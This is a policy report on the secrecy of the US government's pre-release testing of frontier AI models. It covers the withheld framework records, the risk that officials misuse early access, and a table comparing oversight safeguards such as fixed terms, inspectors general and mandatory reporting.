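Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but called their passage uncertain under divided government. Wiblin doubts that strong rules could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto yet. He thinks Congress could more easily put money for CAISSI into a spending bill that the president has to sign to keep the government open.

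### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Some secrecy is necessary. Hickok (2026) acknowledged in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a foreign intelligence service with the NSA's test could work out which attacks the government can detect. If the tasks were published, a developer could also train a model on them, which would make the model's score meaningless.

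But secrecy also keeps out people who could correct mistakes. Because Anthropic had published its lattice attack, outside cryptographers could explain why it did not threaten the new encryption standards. They could not do the same for the weaknesses that the companies and governments kept secret. Hickok adds that the order gives the Government Accountability Office no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

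The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which sets the terms on which developers share their models. The administration has kept the framework secret anyway. An official told Axios in August that the government did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), citing national security among its reasons. The framework itself is seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

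In twenty-eight of the records, developers were told which "trusted partners" could use a covered model before its release. The government said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists. This suggests that some companies got early access partly because they were already a developer's customers. Liu's memo would forbid choosing partners on the basis of a commercial relationship.

De Mooy proposes a better line between what to publish and what to keep secret, borrowed from export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government has published the thresholds at which those controls apply but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the abilities that trigger a review, the time limits and the rules for choosing partners, but keep the test tasks secret.

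### How officials could misuse what they learn

A body that sees every frontier model before release has valuable inside information. Officials could give a favoured bank early access, or delay a developer that had criticised the president. An employee could buy shares in a developer after seeing its model score highly. The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it spies on foreign networks. If a model finds a software flaw, the agency might want to use it before anyone repairs it.

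Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has a history of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against AI companies. His evidence comes from the administration's other dealings with business, and the secrecy around the reviews makes it hard to tell whether anything similar has happened in them. The Brennan Center suggested that the sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

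Suspicion can do damage even if officials do nothing wrong. Five Democratic senators warned in August that customers who feared suddenly losing access through a "black-box" process might switch to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

### Which safeguards would have helped CAISSI?

| Safeguard | What it might have changed in 2026 | How a government could get around it |
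|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for stated reasons | The White House would have had to justify removing Burns | Leave the post to an acting director |
| Inspector general with security clearance | Somebody could have investigated who stopped the reports, and why | Dismiss the inspector, or delay until the findings no longer matter |
| Regular reports to the legislature | Congress would have noticed a missing report on the day it was due | Send a vague report, or classify most of it |
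| Published methods and thresholds | Outsiders could have spotted a change in standards | Follow different rules in private |

A fixed term would probably have helped Burns, but not the centre after July, when it had no permanent director to protect. Inspectors general can find out what went wrong, as they did with the unsent report about the hijacker's visa, but those investigations came years too late to prevent anything.

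Regular reports look the most useful of the four because a missed deadline is public. De Mooy proposes requiring yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. She also wants developers to receive written reasons for a decision and be able to appeal to another authority.

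Congress could apply the same approach to CAISSI's assessments. The law might require the centre to publish an unclassified summary within 60 days of a model's release, unless a named White House official sent the relevant committees a written objection. White House staff could still keep a dangerous detail secret, but they could no longer block a summary without telling Congress.
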